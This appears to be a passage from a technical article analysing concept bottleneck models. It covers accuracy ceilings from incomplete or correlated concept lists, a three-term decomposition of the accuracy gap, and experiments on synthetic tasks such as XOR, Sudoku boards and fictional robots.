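The range is much wider when there are many labels. Suppose there are 200 equally common species and the concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the species form 100 pairs with identical concepts, the accuracy ceiling is 50%. But if each combination of concepts points to one species with 92% probability, and the other 8% is spread evenly over the remaining 199, the uncertainty is still about 1 bit and the ceiling is 92%. Both cases get about the same information-based score, so that score alone isn't enough to tell which ceiling applies. Above 1 bit, Sason and Verdú list a tighter bound, e ≤ 1 − 2^(−H). At 2 bits it limits the error to 75%, whereas half the entropy gives a useless limit of 100%.

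### Parity, majority and AND

Consider three concepts, each present half the time and independent of the others, so that all eight combinations are equally common. The label follows one of three rules:

- Parity: the label is "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present.
- Majority: the label is "yes" if at least two are present.
- AND: the label is "yes" only if all three are present.

The table gives the ceiling for each rule, with the remaining uncertainty H(Y | C) in brackets. These values do not depend on which concepts are removed, because each rule is symmetric in the three concepts.

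| Concepts kept | Parity | Majority | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% (0 bits) | 100% (0 bits) | 100% (0 bits) |
| 2 | 50% (1 bit) | 75% (0.5 bits) | 87.5% (0.25 bits) |
| 1 | 50% (1 bit) | 75% (0.81 bits) | 87.5% (0.41 bits) |
| 0 | 50% (1 bit) | 50% (1 bit) | 87.5% (0.54 bits) |

Under parity, the missing concept always determines whether the count is odd or even, so the other two are useless for predicting the label without it. Yeh and colleagues used the same rule, with any number of concepts, to motivate their completeness score. Under this rule, the score falls from 1 to 0 when a single concept is missing. If parity determined the label from 112 concepts, knowing 111 of them would predict it no better than knowing none.

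The result is different when the label is the majority vote of three concepts. If two concepts are known, they agree half the time, and the label then matches them. When they disagree, the third concept decides the label, and a guess is right half the time. The accuracy ceiling is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. If only one concept is known, the label matches it unless both of the others have the opposite value, which happens a quarter of the time, so the ceiling is again 75%.

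Going from two concepts to one thus does not lower accuracy, although the information about the label falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.19. With two concepts, the rule is always right on half the cases and right half the time on the rest, so a person would know which cases to check. With one concept, every answer has the same 25% chance of being wrong. These two situations lie exactly on the two entropy bounds. With two concepts the error is half the entropy, and with one concept it is the smallest error that Fano's inequality allows. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) shows that, for two labels, every point on Fano's bound is attained by some task.

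Under AND, the correct answer is "yes" for only one combination in eight. Once any concept is missing, no rule is more accurate than always answering "no", so removing the remaining concepts does not reduce accuracy further.

### Duplicates and the order of removal

If a fourth concept is added that is an exact copy of the third, removing either one loses no accuracy under any of the three rules. Removing both loses as much accuracy as removing the third concept did before the copy was added.

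The copy also makes the order of removal matter. A removal curve plots accuracy against the number of concepts kept, and the majority rule with a duplicate can produce two different curves:

| Order of removal | 4 kept | 3 kept | 2 kept | 1 kept | 0 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, third, second, first | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| First, copy, second, third | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

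Both curves fall by a total of 50 points, but at different steps. A researcher who saw only the first order would conclude that one concept in four was unnecessary, while one who saw only the second would think the first concept unusually important. The information that features provide also depends on order. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection* (Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister, 2014) uses the chain rule, which adds up what each of N features contributes given those before it. The total is the same for all N! orders, but the separate contributions can differ. ConceptSHAP averages over these orders, so it does not predict the accuracy lost in any particular removal.

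Duplicates are the extreme case of redundancy, where several concepts carry the same information about the label. Parity is the extreme case of synergy, where concepts carry information only in combination. Naghibi and colleagues compare the information in two features separately with the information in both together:

I(A; Y) + I(B; Y) − I(A, B; Y).

A positive result indicates redundancy, and a negative result indicates synergy. For two copies of a concept that determines a balanced yes-or-no label, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For the XOR task from the previous section, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

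This difference can hide both effects if they occur together. Suppose one group contains concepts P and Q, and another contains a copy of P and a concept R, where P, Q and R are independent and each is present half the time. The label has four possible values, recording whether P is present and whether exactly one of Q and R is present. Each group alone supplies 1 bit about the label, and together they supply 2, so the difference is zero. Yet both groups supply the same bit, whether P is present, and the other bit can be determined only by combining them.

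Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed separating redundancy and synergy into nonnegative parts. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) divides the information in two variables into shared, unique and synergistic parts. Under this division, removing one of two concepts loses its unique part and the synergistic part, but the shared part remains in the other concept.

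Redundancy and synergy also affect searches for a smaller concept list. When the label is the parity of three concepts, a search that starts from nothing and adds one concept at a time finds no benefit in the first or second, and may stop before it reaches the third. A search that starts from the full list and removes one concept at a time finds at the first step that all three are essential. It also handles duplicates correctly if it recalculates the losses after every removal, but if it deletes every concept whose initial loss was zero, it deletes both copies.

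### Correlated concepts

Real concepts are rarely independent, and correlations between them can greatly change how much accuracy is lost when one is removed. Skirzyński and colleagues built an AND task from Sudoku boards, with 27 concepts that record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each concept were independently true half the time, only one board in about 134 million would be valid. The benchmark instead makes half the boards valid and creates invalid ones by corrupting valid boards, for instance by swapping two digits within a column. This swap makes two rows invalid, so removing one row concept loses no accuracy on these boards because the concept for the other row is still false.

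A missing concept can also be partly predictable from the concepts that remain. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact ceiling on accuracy for a model with Gaussian concepts and a label that depends on whether a weighted sum of concepts and noise is above zero. The formula allows any number of concepts, but the simplest case has one known concept k and one missing concept u.

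Let k have variance 1, and let u = r × k + v, where v is independent of k and has variance s². The label is "yes" when a × k + b × u + noise is positive, and the noise has variance σ². The best accuracy from k alone is then

ceiling = ½ + (1/π) × arctan( |a + b × r| / √(b² × s² + σ²) ).

The numerator combines the direct effect of k with what k reveals about u. The denominator contains the part of u that k cannot reveal, plus the noise. If a, b and s are all 1 and there is no noise, k and u together determine the label, so the ceiling before removal is 100%. After u is removed, the results are:

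| Relation between k and u | Ceiling from k alone | Cost of removing u |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 (they rise together) | 81% | 19 points |
| r = 0 (independent) | 75% | 25 points |
| r = −0.5 (one falls as the other rises) | 65% | 35 points |

A negative correlation increases the loss here because a high k favours "yes" directly but also suggests a low u, which favours "no". At r = −1 the two effects cancel and k becomes useless. So even if a missing concept is correlated with the remaining ones, they may not be able to replace it.

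Parisini and colleagues tested the idea by training models on 600 simulated datasets with several known concepts. The concept bottleneck models were less accurate when correlations with the missing concepts opposed the correlations among the known concepts than when they reinforced them. Black-box accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, so the opposing correlations did not make the task itself harder. However, annotated concepts are usually binary, and the formula does not apply exactly to binary concepts.

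### Rare labels and the chance baseline

Keeping the more informative of two concepts can even result in lower accuracy than keeping the other. Naghibi and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. One feature is present in every member of the first class and half of the second. The other is present in 90% of the first class and 30% of the second. The first feature carries slightly more information about the class (0.31 bits against just under 0.30), but the second allows higher accuracy (80% against 75%).

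The disagreement is greater when one class is rare. In another example from Naghibi and colleagues, 90% of cases belong to the common class, and a feature marks every rare case but also 20% of the common ones. In a sample of 100 cases, it would mark the 10 rare cases and 18 common ones. They report an error of 18% for a rule that follows this feature. A rule that always predicts the common class is wrong only 10% of the time, and no rule based on the feature does better, because most of the marked cases are still common. The feature removes 0.21 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the class and narrows the search for rare cases from 100 to 28, but it does not raise the accuracy ceiling.

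The same imbalance makes a completeness score sensitive to its definition of chance. For two labels, the usual choice is 50%. Under AND, an empty concept list already supports an accuracy of 87.5%, so its score is

(0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

A list with no concepts would appear three-quarters complete. If "chance" instead means always giving the most common label, the baseline is 87.5% and the empty list scores 0. If it means guessing each label as often as it occurs, the baseline is (7/8)² + (1/8)² = 78% and the empty list scores 0.43.

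The most common label is the most sensible baseline, because the best rule would predict it without any concepts. But this baseline also gives a score of 0 to lists with one or two of the three AND concepts, although one concept supplies 25% of the information about the label and two supply 54%. With 200 equally common species, all three baselines are 0.5%, so the choice makes no difference. It matters most for tasks such as detecting a rare disease, where reporting the score of an empty list would reveal the problem.

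### Three parts of the accuracy gap

The ceiling describes the best possible rule, but a trained model may do worse than this, or better if its concept scores contain leakage. To separate the possible causes of an accuracy gap, one can insert two intermediate accuracies between the black-box baseline and the bottleneck model. One is the concept-only ceiling. The other is the accuracy of the chosen kind of label predictor, such as a single linear layer, when it is trained and tested on true concept labels. The gap is then the sum of three terms:

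- Concept-set term: black-box accuracy minus the concept-only ceiling.
- Label-predictor term: the ceiling minus the accuracy of the chosen label predictor on true concepts.
- Concept-score term: the accuracy of that label predictor on true concepts minus the actual accuracy of the bottleneck model.

The two intermediate accuracies cancel, so the terms always add up to the gap. The invented figures below show three ways this can happen. In the first two models, the label is the majority of three concepts, but the list contains only two of them. In the third, the label is the parity of three concepts, and the list is complete.

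| | Majority, hard scores | Majority, soft scores with leakage | Parity, complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Concept-only ceiling | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Linear label predictor on true concepts | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Bottleneck model | 72% | 95% | 50% |
| Concept-set term | 23 | 23 | −2 |
| Label-predictor term | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Concept-score term | 3 | −20 | 0 |
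| Accuracy gap | 26 | 3 | 48 |

The concept list is incomplete in the model with the smallest gap and complete in the model with the largest. The parity model fails because, as with XOR, a linear layer trained in the standard way predicts no better than chance. Even the best linear rule gets only six of the eight combinations right.

The concept-set term would never be negative if the black box were perfect and the images showed every concept. Real networks learn from limited data and can miss patterns that the concepts make obvious. In the robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting the concepts made the bottleneck with the right vocabulary outperform the black box. The term can also be negative when the annotations include something the image does not show, such as the colour of a bird's hidden leg.

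The label-predictor term cannot be negative, because the ceiling is the maximum over all rules, including the chosen one. An estimate of the term can still be negative, because nobody knows P(y | c) for real data and researchers must estimate the ceiling by training a classifier on concept annotations. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) trains such an "oracle" on an artificial dataset and finds lower accuracy with five concepts than with nine. If the classifier falls short of the true ceiling, the concept-set term is overestimated and the label-predictor term is underestimated by the same amount, so their sum is still correct.

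The concept-score term is positive when the encoder's mistakes cause errors in the label predictor. It becomes negative when leakage supplies more useful information than those mistakes destroy. For example, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck without one of its three concepts and still reached over 90% accuracy when the concept loss had little weight. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that accuracy with an incomplete concept list about matched accuracy with a complete one under weak concept supervision, but fell under strong supervision.

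A negative concept-score term can also result from errors in the annotations. If annotators recorded "scales" wrongly for 10% of the lizards and salamanders in the reptile example, while an encoder learned to recognise scales perfectly, the recorded concepts would support an accuracy of 94% and the encoder's scores 100%, a difference of −6 points without any leakage. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier reached only 37.5% accuracy from the annotations of individual photographs, far below the over 70% commonly reported for bottleneck models. They do not treat 37.5% as a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and a model may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits.

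Encoder errors and leakage have opposite effects on the concept-score term, so a value of zero may mean that both are present and cancel out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) partly avoids this by comparing many subsets of concepts. It sorts the concepts by their correlation with the label, starting with the weakest, and trains one linear classifier on the first few predicted concepts and another on the same concepts' true values. It then adds more concepts from the list, repeats the comparison, and counts only the subsets where the predicted concepts do better. Encoder errors on one subset therefore cannot cancel leakage found on another, although the two can still cancel within a subset.

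Removing a concept does not change the black-box baseline, so the concept-set term rises by as much as the ceiling falls. The accuracy gap may not change, however. In the parity example, removing one concept lowers the ceiling from 100% to 50% and raises the concept-set term by 50 points. But the linear label predictor already had only chance accuracy, so the label-predictor term falls by 50 points and the gap stays at 48 points.

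## Does the gap vanish when the concepts fix the label by construction?

The gap can remain, because a complete concept set removes only the concept-set term. The terms for the label predictor and the concept scores can still be large. Researchers can easily check this in synthetic tasks, where they write the rule that connects the concepts to the label. In one task, the bottleneck model does no better than random guessing even though the concepts determine the label exactly. In another, it scores 98% even though the true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy.

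### Three toy tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tested bottleneck models on three small artificial tasks, XOR, Trigonometry and Dot. Each dataset had 3,000 examples, with 600 kept for testing. The bottleneck models used joint training and a single linear layer as the label predictor. The black-box baseline had the same kind of encoder and linear last layer, but hundreds of unsupervised units in place of the two or three concept scores.

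In XOR, the input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether each number is above 0.5, and the label is their XOR, so the concept-only ceiling is 100%. The black box scored 99.3%, but the bottleneck scored 51.3% with hard scores and 51.4% with soft ones. A model would also score 51.3% by giving the same answer to all 600 test examples if 308 of them belonged to that class. This fits the earlier finding that a linear layer trained on XOR in the standard way does no better than chance.

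Soft scores could have let the model predict the label correctly. Suppose the encoder gave scores of 0.51 and 0.51 when both concepts are present, 1 and 0.49 when only one is, and 0 and 0 when neither is. Rounding these scores gives the correct concept values in every case. Their sums are 1.02, 1.49 and 0, so a linear rule that answers "yes" above 1.25 would always be right. But scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce a high concept loss, and the trained models did not learn this solution.

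In Trigonometry, three hidden numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The model sees seven numbers computed from them. Each concept records whether one hidden number is positive, and the label is "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is positive. The third concept is irrelevant. Half the time h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, and the label follows from the concepts. The other half of the time they have opposite signs, and the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative. The ceiling is therefore

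½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

The bottleneck with hard scores reached 77.8%. The excess may be due to chance, since the standard error for 600 test examples is about 1.8 points. A jointly trained encoder could also have shifted its thresholds to help predict the label. Chance can't explain the soft model's 98.4%, which almost equals the black box's 98.5%.

The soft model could exceed the ceiling because its scores can show how large each hidden number is. Suppose the scores for "h₁ is positive" and "h₂ is positive" are σ(h₁) and σ(h₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Since 1 − σ(h₂) = σ(−h₂), the two scores add up to more than 1 exactly when h₁ is greater than −h₂, which is when the label is "yes". With h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −1, the scores are 0.88 and 0.27, and their sum of 1.15 correctly gives "yes". With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −2, they are 0.73 and 0.12, and their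 sum of 0.85 correctly gives "no". Both pairs round to "present, absent", so a model can't distinguish the two cases from hard scores alone.

Dot uses two arrows in a plane, v₁ and v₂, with uniformly random directions. The label is "yes" when their dot product is positive, meaning the angle between them is less than 90°. Each concept records whether one arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the two reference arrows point in opposite directions. Therefore, when exactly one concept is present, v₁ and v₂ lie on the same side of a dividing line.

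The ceiling is again 75%. If both arrows lie on the same side, each has an angle between −90° and 90°, measured from the middle of that side. The possible pairs of angles fill a square with sides of 180°. The pairs that differ by more than 90° fill two triangles in opposite corners, which together cover a quarter of the square, so the label is "yes" three-quarters of the time. If the arrows lie on opposite sides, reversing one of them gives the first case and swaps the labels, so the label is "no" three-quarters of the time.

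To reach 75%, a rule must output "yes" when exactly one concept is present. This is XOR again, so a linear layer performs at chance. The hard and soft bottlenecks scored 48.0% and 48.2%, compared with 97.6% for the black box.

The three-term split from the previous section separates these cases. The row for the linear label predictor gives the theoretical prediction for a layer with standard training, because the experiments did not measure such a layer.

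| | XOR, hard | Trigonometry, hard | Trigonometry, soft | Dot, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Concept-only ceiling | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Linear label predictor on true concepts | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Bottleneck model | 51.3% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 48.0% |
| Concept-set term | −0.7 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 22.6 |
| Label-predictor term | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
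| Concept-score term | −1.3 | −2.8 | −23.4 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy gap | 48.0 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 49.6 |

XOR and Dot have almost the same gap for different reasons. A label predictor with a hidden layer could close the whole gap on XOR, but only about half of it on Dot. On Trigonometry it would not help, since the best rule for the true concepts is already linear.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give XOR and Trigonometry as examples of labels that are not a linear function of the concepts, and Dot as an example of incomplete concepts. By the calculation above, however, Trigonometry's problem is incompleteness and Dot has both problems. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues closed the gap by adding units that let more information through the bottleneck. Models with these extra units, including concept embedding models, kept the linear label predictor and scored at least 96.7% on all three tasks, but their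 scores don't show which problem caused the gap.

### Sudoku: 27 conditions that must all hold

A linear layer can't represent XOR, but it can represent AND. In the Sudoku benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, the label is an AND of 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A rule that counts the true concepts and answers "valid" only when all 27 are true is therefore always right.

The difficulty is that a valid board needs 27 correct concept scores. If each score is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a valid board is

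1 − (1 − ε)²⁷.

An error rate of 1% per concept thus spoils about 24% of valid boards, and an error rate of 3% spoils about 56%.

Real errors are not independent, because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. Skirzyński and colleagues drew the boards as images with handwritten digits, at either 50 or 10 pixels per cell. A separate network reads the digits, and the concept encoder works from its readings. The formula overestimates the share of boards with an error at both resolutions:

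| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concepts detected correctly | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, if errors were independent | 50% | 89% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, measured | 25.4% | 58.7% |
| Valid boards that appear invalid | about 20% | about 56% |

At 50 pixels, boards have 0.7 wrong concepts on average, but the errors are concentrated on a quarter of the boards, which have two to three each. Even with this clustering and a concept accuracy of 97.5%, the model would reject a fifth of the valid boards.

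The benchmark measures how much checking a model can take over from people. A model labels a board only if its confidence passes a threshold, which is set so that 99% of the labels it gives are correct. It defers the rest to a person, who can verify some of the concepts and let the model try again. The work saved is the share of boards that the model labels minus the average share of concepts that people verify. For example, the standard bottleneck model labelled 84.0% of boards at 50 pixels when people verified up to three concepts on each deferred board. This took 2.1% of all possible concept checks, so the model saved 81.9% of the work.

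The table gives the work saved, averaged over ten runs, for the black box, the standard bottleneck model and three richer designs. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of learned numbers instead of one score. A probabilistic bottleneck model uses a probability distribution over such lists. An energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict the label together, and it predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept.

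| | 50 px, no checks | 50 px, up to 3 | 50 px, all | 10 px, no checks | 10 px, up to 3 | 10 px, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |
| Standard bottleneck | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Concept embedding | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

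Many of the differences between the concept-based models are uncertain, with standard errors of up to 15 points, but their advantage over the black box is clear. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the concept-based models do better because they learn to detect each condition separately, while the black box has to learn the whole rule from 600 training boards. The architecture is another likely reason, because the concept encoder combines digits by row, column and block, the groups that the rule uses, whereas the black box is a general-purpose image network. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the encoder's design rather than from the concept annotations.

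The 99% target also makes the task demanding. With a target of 90%, the standard bottleneck model labelled 99.4% of boards without help at 50 pixels and 94.5% at 10 pixels.

Verifying more concepts did not always save more work, partly because the label predictor had not learned the AND rule well. An invalid board breaks at least two conditions. Even when given the true concept values, the standard model gave boards that break two conditions an average 0.89 probability of being valid, compared with 0.77 for boards that break three and 0.54 for boards that break four. As a result, about 42% of the boards it deferred at 50 pixels stayed deferred after a person had verified all 27 concepts. The concept embedding model was wrong about such boards less often, and only 12% of its deferred boards stayed deferred.

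A linear layer can represent AND, but it needs large weights for its output to drop from almost certainly valid to almost certainly invalid when two of the 27 concepts change. The standard model's label predictor was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which may explain its poor estimates. People who already know the rule can avoid this problem by building it into the model. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, the black box lost about 20 points of accuracy, a learned label predictor lost about five, and a bottleneck model with the rule built in lost none.

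### Robots: almost the rule's own concepts

In the robot task from the first section, images of 32 × 32 pixels show fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on the following score:

- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- minus 3 points for knees
- minus 2 points for elbows
- minus 16.5 points for every robot.

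A robot with a positive score is very likely a Glorp, and one with a negative score is very likely a Drent. The rule includes a little randomness, so a robot with a score of 0.5 is a Glorp 89% of the time, and one with a score of 1.5 is a Glorp more than 99% of the time. Someone who knows every feature can reach 99% accuracy.

The label depends on a weighted sum, which suits a linear label predictor. This does not explain why, in the first section's results, the bottleneck model with this rule's concepts starts below the black box, or why it reaches only 92% after every correction when the rule allows 99%.

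It stops at 92% because the list is not quite complete. Skirzyński and colleagues call it the "oracle" list, but they left out elbows on purpose. Consider a robot with three of the five six-point features, flat feet and no knees. Without elbows its score is 1.5 and it is almost certainly a Glorp; with elbows its score is −0.5 and it is probably a Drent. If elbows are not on the list, the best guess for such robots is right only 55% of the time. The same happens to robots with two of the six-point features, pointy feet and knees. If all combinations of features are equally common, these two groups make up 15.6% of robots, and the ceiling is

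0.844 × 1 + 0.156 × 0.55 ≈ 93%.

The corrected model is therefore within about a point of the best accuracy its concepts allow. Leaving out elbows, the feature with the smallest weight, lowers accuracy by about six points.

The model starts out less accurate than the black box mainly because its encoder can't detect knees. Correcting its knee predictions adds information that the encoder couldn't get from the small image. This also helps explain how the corrected bottleneck can beat the black box, which receives only that image.

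The 92.0% accuracy requires perfect corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. The model then reached 88.6%, about level with the black box, when the expert could correct one concept per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert could correct them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model, was also right about 80% of the time overall, but accuracy reached only 83.9% when it could correct one concept and 83.6% when it could correct them all. Its answers about knees were no better than chance, and knees needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and Gemini's answers for knees alone, the results swapped too.

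One experiment with this list effectively removed the knees concept by requiring its weight to be zero or positive. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero and the label predictor ignored knees. Its training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. The same calculation as above gives ceilings of 93.0% with knees and 91.3% without them, so theory predicts a small drop.

Ignoring knees made the model more accurate before corrections, because it no longer relied on a score that was little more than noise. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight, and the model ended up less accurate than the original. So whether removing a concept raises or lowers accuracy can depend on whether anyone will correct that concept.

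### A list that annotators might write

The faulty list from the first section replaces "pointy feet" with the six foot subtypes in the training data, as annotators working from examples might, so it does not cover the feet of 40% of the test robots.

For the 60% of robots with familiar feet, the list shows whether the feet are pointy, so the ceiling stays at 93.0%. For the other 40%, it doesn't show this, and the ceiling is 77.4%. The measured accuracies after correction, 92% and 77%, are close to these values. Across all robots, the ceiling is 0.6 × 93.0 + 0.4 × 77.4 = 86.8%.

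These figures give an approximate three-term split, using accuracy after all corrections as an estimate of the label predictor's accuracy on true concepts. The estimate is inexact because the experiment corrected only robots for which a correction had a reasonable chance of changing the prediction.

| | The rule's concepts, without elbows | The annotators' list |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | about 88% | about 88% |
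| Concept-only ceiling | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| After correcting every concept | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Bottleneck model | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Concept-set term | about −5 | about 1 |
| Label-predictor term | about 1 | about 1 |
| Concept-score term | about 7.5 | about 8 |
| Accuracy gap | about 3.5 | about 10 |

The annotators' list widens the gap by about seven points, and the lower ceiling accounts for six of them. But most of the ten-point gap comes from poor concept detection, as it would with the better list.

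### Why richer models do not recover the missing feet

The three richer designs let information from the image reach the label predictor in addition to the listed concepts. Since the images show whether the feet are pointy, these models could in principle make up for the gap in the list. Their accuracies with perfect corrections were:

| | Rule's list, no corrections | Rule's list, all corrected | Annotators' list, no corrections | Annotators' list, all corrected |
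|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

Two of the designs avoided most of the initial accuracy loss from the annotators' list, but none of the designs outperformed the black box when using that list. The reason was different for each design.

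The concept embedding model encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but its label predictor couldn't use that information. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's foot embeddings whether a robot's feet were pointy. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was at least 99% accurate on other such robots, but one trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones over four runs. The embeddings represented the shape of unfamiliar feet differently, and the label predictor had learned only from familiar ones. Its accuracy was about 90% on robots with familiar feet and between 71% and 83% on the rest.

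The probabilistic model lost information when people corrected it. A correction replaces a concept's representation, which comes from the image, with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". The model learns these two vectors by matching them to its concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, as with knees, the vectors end up nearly identical. The correction then removes the information from the image and adds almost none. With the annotators' list, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3% after up to three corrections, and returned to 86.1% only after all corrections were made.

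Learning the incomplete concepts reduced the energy-based model's accuracy. The model encodes the image once and uses that encoding for both the concepts and the label. Retraining it without the concept terms in its loss raised its accuracy before corrections by about eight points, on both familiar and unfamiliar feet. An incomplete concept list can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model can use other information from the image to predict the label.

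### Concept lists made by machines

Annotation is expensive, so some developers use other models to do it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three ways, each with 12 concepts. The first kept the annotators' list but used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to detect which concepts were present. The second used a list written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third used a list of single words that CLIP ranked highly. Their standard bottleneck was a version designed for lists without human annotations.

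| | Standard bottleneck, no corrections | Standard bottleneck, all corrected | Concept embedding, no corrections | Concept embedding, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' list, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| List by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

Correcting the concepts lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy by up to 18 points and that of the probabilistic and energy-based models by 8 to 15 points. The concept embedding model's accuracy barely changed, mainly because the procedure selected only about 5% of robots for correction.

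A control experiment points to leakage. The researchers "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounded to present or absent, so no concept switched between the two. For the standard bottleneck with the language model's list, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, exactly as much as with true values. For the words ranked by CLIP, it fell by 5.2 points in both cases. The model's accuracy had depended on the exact size of the scores, which any correction overwrites. With CLIP's labels for the annotators' list, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the model's own predictions and by 14.7 with true values, so leakage may not explain the whole loss there.

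The same thing can happen with photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion images, correcting all seven concepts raised the accuracy of a bottleneck model trained on clinicians' annotations from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model with machine-made concepts started at 69.7% and fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections, then recovered to 68.8% after all of them. On 25 of the CUB species, a model with machine-made concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers corrected every concept, although they ran this test only once. A small accuracy gap before corrections is therefore not good evidence that a machine-made list contains what the label depends on.

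### A complete list and a rare type

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a second rule that depends on only three robot features. A robot is a Drent if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, and a Glorp otherwise. This is the three-concept AND from the previous section, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. The rule has almost no randomness and doesn't depend on elbows, so the concept list that omits elbows is now complete.

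The bottleneck model scored 83.9% with this complete list, which is lower than the score from always answering "Glorp". The encoder was no better than chance on two of the three concepts that matter, and its errors caused the model to mislabel some robots as Drents. Correcting every concept score raised accuracy to 97.3%, so the list and the label predictor were adequate, and the low accuracy came from the concept scores.

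The list with six separate foot subtypes is also complete here, because the four subtypes it omits do not occur in the data for this rule. With that list, the model reached only 94.1% accuracy after all corrections. Four of the six subtypes each made up 0.5% of the training sample, so the label predictor may have had too few examples to learn what they meant. A complete list of concepts does not guarantee that a model can learn the rule from its training data.

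### Adjusting how much the concepts say

In the tasks so far, the relation between concepts and label is fixed. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* introduced ConceptShapes, a family of artificial datasets in which a parameter, s, adjusts this relation. Each image contains two shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, and the label is the combination of shapes. There are 10, 15 or 21 classes, depending on how many shapes are in use. Five concepts describe the shapes' size, colour, stripes, outline thickness and outline colour. Four optional concepts describe the colours and stripes of the background.

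Each class has a usual pattern of concepts, and each concept in an image follows its class's pattern with probability s. At s = 0.5 the concepts are independent of the class. At s = 1 the class determines all the concepts, and the concepts determine the class if no two classes share a pattern.

A simple case shows what happens in between. Suppose there are two equally common classes. If their patterns differ in one concept, the best rule follows that concept; if they differ in three, it follows the majority of the three. The ceilings are:

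| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.98 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns differ in one concept | 50% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Patterns differ in three concepts | 50% | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |

Extra concepts can raise the maximum achievable accuracy by making the patterns more distinct, which would explain why the "oracle" classifier from the previous section did better with nine concepts than with five.

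None of the concepts is a shape, although the shapes define the class. The list can still be complete at s = 1, because in those images the colours and stripes always accompany particular shapes. If someone drew a triangle in the colours of another class, a prediction based on the concepts would be wrong. Whether I(Y; X | C) = 0 depends on the images in the dataset, so it may no longer hold when the images change, as happened with the robots' feet.

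ConceptShapes does not completely isolate the effect of the concept list, because s changes the black-box baseline as well as the ceiling. Raising s improved every model, including the image network that received no concept labels, since colours and stripes are visible in the images and help any model recognise the class. At s = 0.5, models with a side channel did no worse than the image network, which suggests that they had learned to ignore useless concepts, something a strict bottleneck cannot do.

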